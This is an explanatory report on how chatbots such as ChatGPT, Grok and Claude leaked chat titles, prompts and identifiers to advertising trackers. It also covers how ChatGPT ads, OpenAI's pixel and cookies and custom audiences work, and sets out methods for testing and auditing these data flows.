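Bekos and colleagues found more leaks because they tested more services and did more on each. They counted 21 platforms that sent conversation titles to trackers and nine that sent the user's exact prompt. Both totals count the study assistant iAsk twice, once for its main service and once for its companion mode, so the number of separate services is 20 for titles and eight for prompts. Thirteen of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, leaked titles. Of the seven health services, which include several therapy chatbots, only iAsk's companion mode leaked any conversation content.

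The Stony Brook team also checked whether a recipient could tell whose conversation it had received. Eleven of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles also sent the user's email address, plain or hashed, to a tracking company. On eight of them, the same company received both the title and the email. Writesonic and You.com put the email and the conversation in a single request. On four others, the two requests carried the same cookie or other identifier, so the company could match them. On the last two, Kimi and PolyBuzz, the requests shared no identifier, although the company might still link them through the IP address. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the chat's title and the user's email together in a request to Meta and in another to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

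The conference reviewers who accepted the study were concerned that it relied on a small number of sessions. One recording is enough to establish that a leak exists, so the small number matters more for comparisons of volume. Bekos and colleagues saw more leaks from accounts with Gmail addresses than from others on most of the chatbots where they used both, but they had only one session of each kind and say that a separate study would have to confirm the difference. They have published their traffic logs and analysis scripts, so other researchers can check the matches.

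IMDEA Networks in Madrid published its first results, which it called preliminary, on 6 May. They covered ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The institute found chat titles and links going to companies such as Meta and Google, together with cookies that could identify the user. A blogger, ndurner, objected in *LeakyLM* that the institute had framed the report more dramatically than its evidence allowed, since a leaked link could give access to a chat only on Grok and in some configurations of Perplexity. The objection is fair for links, but titles still reveal the subject of a chat to a company that can't open it.

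In the later paper, all nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. According to Rijo, six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on chat links, titles, prompts or screenshots. The screenshots came from Grok, where a user's page for sharing a conversation sent TikTok a picture of the conversation. The researchers ran each combination of settings once, after trial runs had given the same result every time.

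They tested the apps on a specially prepared phone, because an app has no developer tools that a user can open. About 71 percent of the addresses the apps contacted came from web pages displayed inside the app, rather than from the app's own code. The share was also 71 percent in ChatGPT's app, and it was 98 percent in Grok's. An app can therefore contain the same web trackers as the chatbot's website, but a tester cannot assume that it does. Google Tag Manager and TikTok, for example, appeared only on the websites.

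After the researchers rejected all non-essential cookies, 80.8 percent of the third-party services were still active. This figure counts services that the chatbots contacted, some of which may only report errors or manage the cookie banner, so it does not mean that four-fifths of the leaked titles were still being sent. Still, a company cannot point to its cookie banner as proof that users who rejected cookies were free of trackers.

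### A ChatGPT title sent to Meta

One recording from ChatGPT shows all the parts of a leak together. The law firm Bursor & Fisher reproduced it in a class action complaint against OpenAI filed on 13 May 2026, and PPC Land (2026) described it field by field.

A user had asked ChatGPT about the winner of the 2005 Super Bowl, and ChatGPT had given the chat a title. At 18:18:03 New York time on 28 April, the user's browser sent a request to Meta.

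| Part of the request | Content | What it told Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Address | www.facebook.com/tr/ | That this was a report from Meta's pixel |
| Field "pmd[title]" | "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" | The title of the chat |
| Cookie "c_user" | The user's Facebook ID, unencrypted | Which Facebook account was logged in |
| Cookie "fr" | An encrypted Facebook ID and a code for the browser | The account and browser, even after a recent logout |

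OpenAI put Meta's code on a page whose title came from a conversation, but it did not need to know who the user was on Facebook. Facebook had stored the c_user cookie when the user logged in there, and the browser attached it because the new request also went to facebook.com. Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) explains that a Facebook ID leads to a person's profile and name, so this request connected a named person to the subject of a chat. Someone without a Facebook account would have sent fewer cookies, but one of them, "_fbp", would still have identified the browser.

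According to PPC Land, the complaint also alleges that Google received the same title, along with a hashed copy of the user's email address when the user logged in. The complaint includes a request sent to Google's advertising system 44 seconds earlier, with a cookie that contained the user's Google profile ID.

The law firm that made the recording is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in the result, and no court has yet tested the evidence. But Bekos and colleagues recorded ChatGPT independently a few weeks later and reported that Meta received the conversation title and Google received the user's email address, which supports the two most important allegations. They did not report that Google received the title. Because the email address and the title went to different companies, they placed ChatGPT among the services where no single company received both. That classification may be too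 reassuring for people who use Facebook in the same browser, because Meta can identify them from a cookie without their email address, as the complaint's recording shows.

The third recording, from the Madrid group's May results, shows ChatGPT sending chat titles and links to Google Analytics from free accounts, whether or not the user had accepted cookies. The group saw no requests to Meta. All three recordings show a ChatGPT title reaching an advertising company in spring 2026, but the company differs. OpenAI may have used different trackers for different countries or groups of users.

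Whether this is consistent with OpenAI's promise depends on how its terms described Meta and Google at the time. If a title counts as part of a conversation, then OpenAI's page sent conversation content to companies that sell advertising. The law firm made its recording two days before OpenAI added the clause about marketing partners to its privacy policy. The recording contains no contract, so it cannot establish whether Meta received the title as a service provider, as a marketing partner, or in a role the policy did not mention.

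A recording also can't show what Meta did with the title. Meta may have used it to choose ads, stored it without using it, or discarded it. The Madrid researchers acknowledged in May that they had no evidence of trackers reading conversations. Only the recipients' own records could show how they used the data. But whether a company kept a promise not to share conversations depends only on the transfer itself.

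"Super Bowl 2005 Winner" is also a harmless title, and ChatGPT might write vaguer ones for sensitive subjects. In a comment that PPC Land quoted, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wondered whether OpenAI instructs the model that writes the titles to leave out sensitive details such as health information. A tester without access to OpenAI can investigate this by entering a range of sensitive prompts and reading the titles in the sidebar.

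The leak that Bekos and colleagues recorded no longer exists in that form. OpenAI had removed the trackers from ChatGPT, and xAI had removed them from Grok, by the time the researchers ran their detailed tests of single actions. They confirmed both removals before submitting the study. They give no reason for OpenAI's decision, and the timing alone cannot show whether the lawsuit prompted it. If a tester records ChatGPT today and finds no title going to Meta, that result applies only to the current page. It doesn't cast doubt on the recordings from April and May or show what the next version of the page will send.

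### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreements between the studies come from what the testers did in each session. In the Davis recording, ChatGPT sent a chat identifier to a third party but neither the prompt nor the title. PPC Land's *Your AI chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks* dates the first version of that study to 30 April, so its recordings are about as old as the one in the complaint, and a change to ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the difference. It is more likely that Jazlan and colleagues saw no title because they stopped recording after a single reply, while titles often leave the browser only when the user moves to another chat. An auditor has to open old chats, switch between them, and delete one before concluding that a chatbot doesn't leak titles.

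The choice of prompt also affects which leaks a tester finds. The Davis prompt contained "near me", which led Genspark to display a map and send the prompt to Google. A prompt about grief or debt would probably not have produced a map, so the tester would have missed that leak.

Two disagreements are harder to explain. Jazlan and colleagues found the full prompt in the data that Genspark and ChatOn sent to Clarity, but Bekos and colleagues list only titles for those two services. The services may have changed their settings between April and May, or the Stony Brook search may have missed compressed text. The study describes searching for plain and URL-encoded copies but does not mention decompression. The second disagreement is over Claude, which the Davis team saw send Intercom a page title containing a word from the prompt. The Stony Brook study does not list Claude among the leaking services,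 but it counts only complete titles and prompts, so a single word would not have qualified. Published traffic logs are useful here because a third team could run both searches on the same data.

Location and cookie choice affect which trackers load. Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies on a connection in the eastern United States, which is a good way to find leaks but doesn't test what happens when users refuse. The Madrid team compared three cookie choices in Spain, where privacy law is stricter, so neither study's results can substitute for the other's.

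The studies also define "third party" differently, which matters most for chatbots owned by advertising companies. When someone uses Gemini, the page sends data to Google Analytics, and Google owns both. Jazlan and colleagues counted this as traffic within one company and concluded that Gemini and Meta AI contacted no third parties. The Madrid researchers counted advertising and analytics addresses as third-party services even when they belonged to the chatbot's owner. They found that every service contacted a tracking company, a result that their broader definition made more likely.

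The Davis study's table of results marks Gemini as one of the 15 chatbots that exposed a chat identifier to a third party, but according to the text, Gemini contacted no third parties. Under the study's own definition, the number should probably be 14.

Gemini's traffic to Google Analytics stays within Google, so it isn't sharing with a third party. This doesn't make Gemini more private than a chatbot that sends conversation titles to Google, because Google already has the whole Gemini conversation and could pass it to its advertising business entirely on its own servers. A browser recording that shows no data going to advertising companies is therefore much weaker evidence for Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI than for a chatbot from a company such as OpenAI, whose page has to contact another company before an outside advertising company's code can collect anything.

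## Buying ads to see what an advertiser learns

A browser recording can capture data that leaves ChatGPT's page, such as the chat title that went to Meta in the spring, but it cannot show what OpenAI gives the businesses that buy its ads. The most direct way to find out is for an investigator to open an advertiser account, run a small campaign, and keep everything OpenAI provides.

### Running a campaign as a test

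The tester needs a website and something harmless to advertise, such as a free packing list for day hikes. In OpenAI's template for new campaigns, the tester enters a name, a budget, start and end dates, target countries, and an objective (views or clicks), then writes the context hints and the ad. They should take a screenshot of every menu to record the targeting options. If OpenAI offered a way to target people by the subjects of their past chats, that would be a finding even if the tester never used it.

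Before the ads start, the tester sets the web server to log every request in full, including its address, headers and time. It helps to run two ads, each leading to its own copy of the same page, with OpenAI's measurement pixel on only one copy. Any data that reaches the copy without the pixel must come from the click itself.

Next, the tester uses free-plan test accounts to chat about day hikes, with a different seeded prompt for each account, until the ad appears, and then clicks it. The tester knows which account and conversation led to each click, and can search everything on the advertiser's side for the prompt, the chat's title and identifier, and the account's name and email address. This search can include the Referer header, which browsers send to a website to identify the page the visitor came from. Browsers normally shorten it to the name of the previous site. If it contained a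 chat's full address, the advertiser would have the chat's identifier.

If the business uses a Sponsored Agent, the tester should also check OpenAI's claim that the agent receives only the messages users send it directly. The tester can enter a seeded prompt in the ordinary chat, open the agent from the ad, send it a different message, and check whether the agent also receives the seeded prompt.

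OpenAI also has an Advertiser API, which lets a company's software manage ads and request performance figures, according to OpenAI's *Ads* page for developers. The tester should request every field and breakdown the API offers, in case it divides the totals more finely than the dashboard does.

| What the tester examines | What to record | What would count against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and Advertiser API | Every field, and the smallest number that appears | Text, titles or topics from users' chats |
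| The link behind the ad | Every part, compared across several clicks | A topic that the advertiser did not write, or a code that stays the same for one user |
| The web server's log | Address, headers and time of each visit | A chat's title or full address |
| Uploaded customer lists | Each message about matches and list size | Any sign of which people matched |
| Sponsored Agent | All text that reaches the business | Text from the user's other chats |

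Real users will also see the ads, and some will click, so the server log will include their IP addresses. A careful tester deletes those entries and analyses only visits from test accounts and volunteers.

The results go out of date quickly. Perloff reported in The Information's *OpenAI's First Advertisers Can't Prove ChatGPT Ads Work* that buyers complained of receiving little data in the first months of ChatGPT ads. A test from February 2026 would have missed two changes since then. OpenAI has added conversion reports, and in June it took on the data company LiveRamp as a measurement partner, according to Search Engine Journal's *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*.

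### What arrives with a click

The most detailed public evidence about ad links is in *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, by an independent researcher who uses the pen name Buchodi. In the spring of 2026, Buchodi captured ads and links on phones whose owners had agreed to take part.

One link led to the food-delivery service Grubhub. It contained labels that Grubhub uses to sort its visitors, including "chatgptpilot" for the source of the visit and "nbchinese" for the ad. It also contained the click identifier and a second encrypted code. No part of the link repeated the user's words.

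Anybody who has the link can still tell when its code was created, because the codes use a standard format called Fernet, which leaves the creation time unencrypted. From a Home Depot link, Buchodi worked out that OpenAI created the code at 11:30:08 UTC on 26 April, 95 seconds before the browser opened the shop's page. An advertiser can therefore learn almost exactly when a particular visitor was using ChatGPT. This is a minor detail, but it concerns one person, whereas OpenAI says advertisers receive only aggregated information.

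Fernet codes differ each time, even when their contents are identical, so an advertiser should not be able to recognise a returning user by comparing them. A tester can check this by using one account to click ads in two clean browsers, then checking whether any part of the links matches.

The labels that advertisers put in their ad links often hint at the subject of the chat. One account in Buchodi's group received six different ads in six conversations. A chat about tours in Beijing produced a link containing "beijing003", and one about basketball produced a link with the labels "nba" and "playoffs". The labels identify only the ad, but they are a clue to the subject because OpenAI picks ads to fit the conversation. The clue can be misleading, as when Grubhub's ad for Chinese food appeared while the user was planning a trip to the Great Wall.

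### The measurement pixel and the __obi cookie

After someone clicks an ad, most of the data goes from the shop to OpenAI, through a measurement pixel on the shop's pages. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *JavaScript Pixel*, the shop can report that a visitor looked at a product, added items to a basket, booked an appointment or paid. It can also send the visitor's hashed email address, a hashed customer number, and their city and postcode in plain text.

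Shops can also report purchases from their own servers, using OpenAI's Conversions API. A visitor's browser cannot record this transfer, but an ordinary advertiser can document it without OpenAI's help because the advertiser sends the data.

The guide includes an option to exclude an event from "future user-level personalization". The option is off unless the shop turns it on, which implies that OpenAI may use a purchase on another website to choose the ads the buyer later sees in ChatGPT. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported in June that OpenAI's policy in Europe names data from advertisers as a source for personalised ads. OpenAI's help page for users lists only signals from ChatGPT itself, such as past chats and clicks on ads.

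To use a purchase in this way, OpenAI has to recognise the buyer, which it could do with a hashed email address. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, September 2026) describes another possible method, a cookie named __obi.

When someone opens ChatGPT in a browser, the page may create a random identifier. OpenAI's server then issues a token, valid for 60 seconds, that pairs the identifier with a code for the user's account. The browser sends the token to OpenAI's server for collecting ad data, which stores the identifier in the browser as the __obi cookie for a year. If the same browser later opens a shop's page that contains OpenAI's pixel, it sends the cookie to OpenAI.

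A cookie needs a special setting for the browser to send it from one company's page to another company's server in this way. Of OpenAI's identifiers, only __obi has that setting, so on the shop pages Buchodi tested, the browser sent __obi and blocked OpenAI's other cookies. OpenAI received the same __obi value from Buchodi's own phone on 12 commercial websites, including the pet shop Chewy and the furniture shop Wayfair. In several months of traffic that Buchodi had from 936 pixels, 12 of 30 different __obi values appeared with more than one advertiser.

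OpenAI also received the page addresses. The pixel removed the part of each address after the question mark, where search terms usually are, but kept the rest. Some of the remaining addresses named a medical condition or belonged to a debt service. The developer guide suggests that OpenAI receives less, because it describes the pixel as adding only the page's "origin", which means the site without the individual page.

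Buchodi's traffic also contained personal details that the shops had not deliberately sent. The pixel can collect email addresses and phone numbers from forms, page text, and the tool a site uses to feed data to its trackers, and it hashes them before sending them. Details collected this way appeared in 685 events, while details that shops had supplied on purpose appeared in 255. Automatic matching, the setting that controls this collection, was on for 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting Buchodi could determine. OpenAI blocks some fields, including passwords, card numbers and diagnoses.

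The browser may send the __obi cookie even if a visitor refuses consent. The developer guide describes a switch that prevents the pixel from reporting events until the visitor agrees. But Buchodi found that the browser sends __obi when it first downloads the pixel's code, before any switch in that code can take effect. A shop that wants to respect a refusal would therefore have to wait for consent before loading the pixel.

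Consent on ChatGPT's own site raises a similar problem. OpenAI classifies __obi as an analytics cookie and asks about analytics and marketing separately. Every token Buchodi decoded recorded consent to analytics, so a user who accepts analytics and refuses marketing probably still gets the cookie. Buchodi asked OpenAI whether this was so, but OpenAI Support said only that it would share the observations internally.

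Buchodi's title overstates the evidence by claiming that ChatGPT "now knows" what people do elsewhere. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ad tracker may know what you do after you leave* and Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) both note that the researcher did not observe the last step, in which OpenAI's servers would match an event from a shop to a ChatGPT account. The token proves that OpenAI had the account code and the identifier together when it set the cookie. OpenAI could therefore make the match, but only its own records could show whether it does.

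The mechanism also has limited reach. Buchodi observed it in Chrome on Android and did not test Chrome on desktop. Safari and all iPhone browsers block this kind of cookie. Only about one in five ChatGPT sessions produced a token. But 196 of the 932 tokens Buchodi decoded belonged to logged-out users, and their identifiers stayed the same for at least 27 days.

None of this breaks the promise to keep conversations from advertisers. The browser returns __obi only to OpenAI's servers, and Tom's Guide notes that nothing in the research suggests that advertisers can read the cookie or anyone's chats. A tester with a campaign can confirm that the cookie doesn't reach advertisers by checking that __obi never appears in their own server log.

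### How a click can reveal a topic

When a user clicks an ad, the advertiser can use the context hint it wrote for that ad to infer what the conversation was about. How much it can infer depends mainly on how rarely the ad appears in conversations that don't match the hint.

Take an invented example in which every user has one chat and 1 user in 1,000 discusses divorce. An advertiser writes a hint about divorce. Its ad appears in 80 percent of the divorce chats and in 0.1 percent of all others, and people are equally likely to click in both. Among a million users, 1,000 discuss divorce and 800 of them see the ad. Of the other 999,000, 999 see it. The probability that a person who clicked had discussed divorce is therefore

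800 ÷ (800 + 999) ≈ 0.44.

The click raises the advertiser's best estimate of the probability from 0.1 percent to about 44 percent and gives the advertiser the visitor's IP address. If the visitor buys something, the advertiser also learns their name.

If the ad appeared in 1 percent of the other chats instead, the result would fall to about 7 percent, and at 0.01 percent it would rise to 89 percent. Loose matching therefore protects users. OpenAI does not treat context hints as exact keywords, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT ads add exclusions, but targeting controls still lag*.

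Testers can estimate the 80 percent figure from a few dozen chats about divorce. The other figure matters just as much but is far harder to measure. By the rule of thumb for clean tests, putting a limit of 0.1 percent on it takes about 3,000 unrelated chats in which the ad never appears. OpenAI could calculate both figures from its own logs.

A cheaper test checks the "guardrails" OpenAI has promised against narrow targeting. The tester submits the same ad for moving boxes several times, with increasingly specific hints, and notes which hints OpenAI accepts. The first could describe people who are moving house, the next people moving out after a separation, and the last people who plan to leave their spouse and have not told them. OpenAI might accept a hint without showing the ad in those conversations, so the tester also has to check with test accounts whether the ad appears there.

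One could reasonably object that none of this is a leak, because a user who clicks an ad chooses to visit the advertiser. The ad is labeled and names the company, and a person who clicks on a divorce lawyer's ad knows the lawyer will infer an interest in divorce. Search engines have worked this way for years, and the lawyer learns just as much from a visitor who types in the firm's web address and opens its page about divorce.

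The objection is convincing when the ad and the hint are about the same thing, but it is much weaker for the moving-box ad. Someone who clicks that ad means to show the shop an interest in boxes. They cannot see the hint about leaving a spouse, so they have not chosen to tell the shop about their marriage.

The objection also doesn't cover people who never click. An earlier version of the pixel guide, OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel*, mentions that some accounts have view-through attribution, which credits an ad with purchases by people who saw it but didn't click. The advertiser receives a total of these purchases. Whether that total can expose anyone depends on how many people it includes and what the advertiser can compare it with.

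### Uploaded lists and small groups

Advertisers can also narrow an ad's audience by uploading a contact list, as 404 Media's test in October showed. According to the Russian news site The Insider, 404 Media placed two ads, both of which told ChatGPT users that OpenAI hires people to read chats. (404 Media had reported in September that OpenAI's contractors employ hundreds of people to read real conversations.)

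According to both The Insider and OpenAI's documentation, the minimum of 25,000 applies to matched users, so the version that requires only 25,000 list entries is probably a mistake.

404 Media's test showed which tools OpenAI offers to an ordinary ad buyer. The Insider and Bot Mutiny relay findings about targeting, which are not evidence about what information advertisers receive in reports or with clicks.

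OpenAI's minimum of 25,000 is high for the industry. The social network X has a minimum of 100 matched users, although its own ad-buying tool does not offer lists with fewer than 500. OpenAI's minimum prevents the simplest attack, in which an advertiser uploads one person's address, runs an ad with a revealing hint, and checks whether the report shows a view.

One remaining gap is the message that appears after an upload. *Custom Audiences Come to ChatGPT Ads*, by the marketing consultant Jon Loomer, shows that when he tried the tool, he got a message that his list had no matched users and that the audience was "too small." If a list with one match produces only the "too small" message, anybody can upload a single address and learn whether its owner uses ChatGPT. A tester can check this by uploading two single-address lists, one with the address of a test account and one with an address that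 has never had an account. Different messages would contradict OpenAI's statement that advertisers cannot see who matched.

The other gap is that advertisers can use shorter lists to exclude people from an ad, according to The Insider. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* says that if an advertiser both includes and excludes people, at least 25,000 matched users must remain. This rule still allows two groups that differ by one person. Suppose a company has a list of 30,000 matched customers. It runs one campaign for all of them and an identical campaign that excludes one customer, Anna. Both groups meet the minimum. If everyone else behaved the same way both times, any difference between the two reports would come from Anna.

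In practice, other people don't behave the same way twice. If one campaign gets 500 views and the other 520, the attacker can't tell whether Anna's view contributed to the difference. An attacker would therefore look for a group in which nobody else can see the ad. For example, the company could combine Anna, who lives in Canada, with 25,000 customers in Japan and run the campaign only in Canada. Every view would then be Anna's, and if the hint was about divorce, a single view would suggest that she had discussed it, even though she hadn't clicked on anything.

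This attack works only if OpenAI checks the size of the group before it applies the country setting. A tester can find out by building such a campaign, with a volunteer in Anna's place, and seeing whether Ads Manager accepts it. But test accounts alone cannot fill a list of 25,000, so the tester needs help from a business that has many customers and a lawful reason to upload their details.

OpenAI could close this gap by counting only people who can see the campaign. It could also withhold any reported number based on fewer than, say, 50 people. Neither measure stops an advertiser from comparing large groups. If the total is 1,051 for one group and 1,050 for the same group without Anna, the advertiser can still subtract to learn that Anna was counted.

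Random noise protects against subtraction. In differential privacy, a company adds a small random number to each total before publishing it. It chooses the noise so that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the company sets ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy but makes the reports less accurate.

When each person adds at most 1 to a count, a common choice is to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. A shop with 1,000 clicks would hardly notice the error. An advertiser who thought there was a 50 percent chance that Anna was in the total could be at most 62 percent sure after seeing the report, because e^0.5 is about 1.65 and 1.65 ÷ 2.65 is about 0.62.

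The method fails if the company adds fresh noise every time it shows the same number. OpenAI updates view and click counts about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. An advertiser who averaged 96 noisy copies of an unchanged count would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 2.8 to about 0.3, which is small enough to detect one person. The company would have to reuse the same noise until the count changes. It would also need to add more noise to counts of views than to counts of people, because one person can see an ad many times.

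A tester can check whether OpenAI withholds small click counts or adds noise to them by comparing its click reports with the server log. If the two match exactly day after day, even on days with only one or two clicks, OpenAI is doing neither. If they differ, there may be other causes. OpenAI checks for fake clicks and may leave some out, and some people close the page before it loads. Noise would push the reported count above the true one about as often as below it, whereas each of these other causes would make the report differ from the log in a consistent direction.

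## Inspecting data flows inside the company

Browser recordings and test campaigns can follow a conversation only as far as OpenAI's servers. Those servers can then send a copy to another company without passing it through the user's device. An ad blocker can't stop this server-side sharing, and a test campaign would reveal it only if the investigator's advertiser account received the data.

Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to share data this way. Meta, Google and TikTok offer advertisers tools similar to OpenAI's Conversions API. Like the shoe shop, a chatbot company that advertises on Facebook wants to know which ads brought in subscribers, and browsers increasingly block the code that used to record this.

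A browser recording sometimes captures the first transfer of data, as it did when ChatGPT's page sent Datadog-format data to OpenAI. Jazlan and colleagues also saw Microsoft's Copilot send data for Clarity, the session replay service, to an address on copilot.microsoft.com. The data contained message identifiers and the order of the messages, but no readable text. Microsoft owns both services, so the data may never have left the company.

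### What the Claude finding shows

In a May 2026 announcement, IMDEA Networks named server-side tracking as one way to link chatbot users to lasting profiles. Its researchers gave the most detail about Claude, which carries no ads, though Anthropic advertises it elsewhere.

Claude's page used Segment, a service that collects events from a website and sends them to other tools. The page downloaded Segment's settings from an Anthropic address, so the researchers could read them. The settings listed eleven destinations for events forwarded from Anthropic's servers, including the conversion tools of Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok, Reddit and Pinterest.

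According to the researchers, the events contained the user's email address, account number, subscription plan and country, codes identifying the browser and session, and the page address, which included the chat's identifier. The researchers listed no prompts or replies. The settings for Meta's pixel allowed the email address, the country and a description of the browser, but blocked the conversation title and the account number. Someone at Anthropic had apparently foreseen that titles could reach Meta. In describing these settings, the researchers don't say whether Meta could receive the page address. Even with the address, Meta could not have opened the chat unless its owner had shared it.

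The researchers inferred the forwarding from the settings and from what the browser sent to Anthropic. They could not watch Anthropic's servers contact the eleven companies. Their evidence shows that Anthropic had set up the forwarding, which makes it likely that data was sent, but not which fields each company received. They saw this setup only after accepting non-essential cookies.

elDiarioAR's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok y Perplexity filtran datos de sus conversaciones* went further, reporting as fact that Claude sends user data to eleven advertising networks. Several of the eleven do other work. Amplitude analyses how people use a product, for example, and HubSpot manages customer contacts. The outlet asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply. In a later paper, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, said that they had notified the affected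 providers and the European data protection authorities. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the finding in public. Its privacy policy was relatively open about the outside companies on its site, however. Jazlan and colleagues singled it out for listing many of them and describing the data they receive.

The Madrid team described a more troubling data flow in Grok. After a user's third message in a session, the browser sent the chat's title and link to a server running Google Tag Manager, a tool that distributes tracking data. The researchers reported that this server passed both on to Meta and TikTok, but again they could record only the transfer from the browser to the server.

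Outsiders can also read a chatbot's content security policy, a list of the domains that its page is allowed to contact. Bekos and colleagues counted 56 outside domains in Claude's policy and 66 in You.com's, but an allowed domain may never receive anything. The policy also doesn't restrict the company's servers, so an auditor has to examine those from the inside.

### An inside audit, step by step

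The audit starts with a map of every system that reads conversations. An auditor should build the map from the permissions on the databases that store them, because a diagram drawn by staff may leave out old or experimental systems. For ChatGPT, the map would include the model that writes the answers, the orchestrator, the software that writes titles, the memory feature, age prediction, safety checks, and the tools that human reviewers use.

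The map also has to cover anything derived from a conversation, such as the orchestrator's summaries and search queries. An auditor would find every log that stores them and every person and program with access to those logs. If a partner such as Criteo could read the logs, it would learn what a user wanted without reading the conversation itself.

The auditor then lists every route by which data leaves the company. Besides live connections, which are the most obvious, these include scheduled file transfers, shared cloud storage, and outside staff's logins to internal tools. For each route, the auditor records the recipient, the fields, and the conditions under which data is sent, such as the user's plan or cookie choice. The auditor can compare the list with the company's network records to check that it is complete. If the records show that 10 terabytes went to outside companies in a week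 and the listed routes account for only 9, the auditor still needs to explain the other terabyte.

The rules for each route protect conversations better if they list the fields that may leave rather than the fields that may not. Suppose a company blocks only a field called "conversation_title". If a developer later adds a field called "chat_summary" for an unrelated feature, it goes to the advertising platform the same day. If the rules permitted only an email address and a country, the new field would stay inside the company until somebody approved it.

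The auditor then compares the fields, purposes and storage periods permitted in each recipient's contract with the logs. The contract also shows the role in which the company received the data. For example, OpenAI's agreement with Meta as it stood on 28 April 2026 could show the role in which Meta received the Super Bowl title.

Some promises concern what happens to data after a company receives it. For example, The Insider reports that OpenAI says it usually deletes advertisers' customer lists within a day. To test this, an auditor can upload a list of invented addresses, wait two days, and search OpenAI's storage, logs and backups for the addresses and their hashes. An outsider could upload the same list but couldn't search OpenAI's systems for it afterwards.

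### Planting records and comparing accounts

An auditor with inside access can search all of the company's outgoing data for seeded prompts, which outside testers cannot do. The auditor enters the prompts through ordinary accounts in several countries, on different plans and with different privacy settings, and must capture the outgoing data before the company encrypts it. The search also needs a control, such as an invented email address that the company openly sends to a marketing partner. If the auditor can't find that address, failing to find the prompts doesn't show that they stayed inside the company.

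A company could also send an advertising platform a code in place of the user's words. If the number 4127 meant "considering divorce", an auditor who searched the data for the user's words would miss it. The auditor can detect such codes by comparing the data sent about accounts that differ only in what their owners discussed.

The auditor could open 20 identical accounts, pick 10 at random to discuss divorce, have the other 10 discuss gardening, and compare every outgoing field across the two groups. If a field has one value for all the divorce accounts and another for all the gardening accounts, it very probably depends on the conversation. A field might also split the accounts evenly for some unrelated reason, but only 2 of the 184,756 ways to choose 10 accounts out of 20 would match that split, so the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 92,000. If the auditor checked 500 such fields,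 the chance of any false alarm would be about half a percent.

The test accounts should not click ads during this comparison, because the two groups will see different ads and a click reveals to the advertiser which ad the person saw. The auditor can test clicks separately by having both groups click the same ad and checking whether the advertiser receives anything that distinguishes the groups.

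An auditor can also decrypt data that outsiders can't. Buchodi found that every ChatGPT ad came with four encrypted tokens, and that only OpenAI's servers have the key. By decrypting the tokens from test accounts, the auditor could see whether they contain a topic or an account number. Even if they did, advertisers could not read them unless OpenAI had shared the key or a decryption tool, so the auditor would need to check who has access to either.

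### Changes after the audit

A clean result is valid only for the settings that the auditor examined. The auditor therefore needs to know who can add a recipient, permit a new field or turn off a filter, and whether a second person has to approve the change. To test this, the auditor can ask an engineer with ordinary permissions to add a forbidden field in a copy of the system and see whether anything stops them, because the written procedure alone is weak evidence. The change history will also show how often staff used emergency powers to bypass approval.

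The company can run the seeded prompts and account comparisons automatically before each release, and the auditor can repeat them on unannounced dates. Settings also change between releases, often without new code, so a change to a forwarding rule should trigger the same tests.

According to the introduction to an episode of *We Get Privacy*, a National Law Review podcast for companies worried about lawsuits over tracking, companies' web trackers work differently from how the companies say they do almost 70 percent of the time. The guest, Ian Cohen, founded a firm that sells software for finding such problems, so the figure needs independent confirmation. But his explanation is plausible whatever the true figure is. Lawyers write the policy, while code determines what happens to the data, and the people responsible for each may rarely talk.

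### What different kinds of assurance prove

Most users will never see an audit of this kind. Companies usually offer something less, and the alternatives differ in what they can establish.

| Form of assurance | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the company has promised | Whether its systems keep the promise |
| Security certificate | That an outside assessor checked certain protections in certain products | Whether the company itself chooses to share data |
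| Privacy assessment by a paid auditor | That the controls in the agreed scope worked in the samples tested | Data flows outside the scope or the samples |
| Automated tracking of data uses | Which programs used labelled data, and whether a rule stopped them | Data without a label, and systems that the tracking does not cover |
| Hardware-backed proof | Which code a server was running when it received the data | Whether that code protects privacy, and what other servers do |

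Samantha Jacobson, OpenAI's vice president of monetization partnerships, gave an assurance of the first kind at an advertising conference in New York. She said OpenAI would protect consumer trust even if that meant losing revenue or partnerships, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. Critics and courts can hold the company to a public statement like this, but it contains no evidence about the company's systems.

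Security certificates don't establish whether a company keeps conversations from advertisers. Many technology companies obtain a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their controls. The report has to cover only security, and the company chooses which products to include. In 2025 OpenAI's report covered its business products and its service for developers, none of which carry ads. Even if a report covered the free plan and found no problems, OpenAI could still be sending conversation titles to a partner, because security controls block unauthorized access and OpenAI would have authorized the transfer.

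A privacy assessment comes closer to testing the promise, but Facebook's experience shows how it can fail. Facebook's 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises required it to hire an outside assessor, and it chose the accounting firm PwC. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. Yet in December 2015 Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The data covered up to 87 million people, according to Digiday. Facebook had designed the privacy programme and was paying PwC to assess it. An assessor of ChatGPT's ads would face the same problem unless they could choose their own tests and publish the results.

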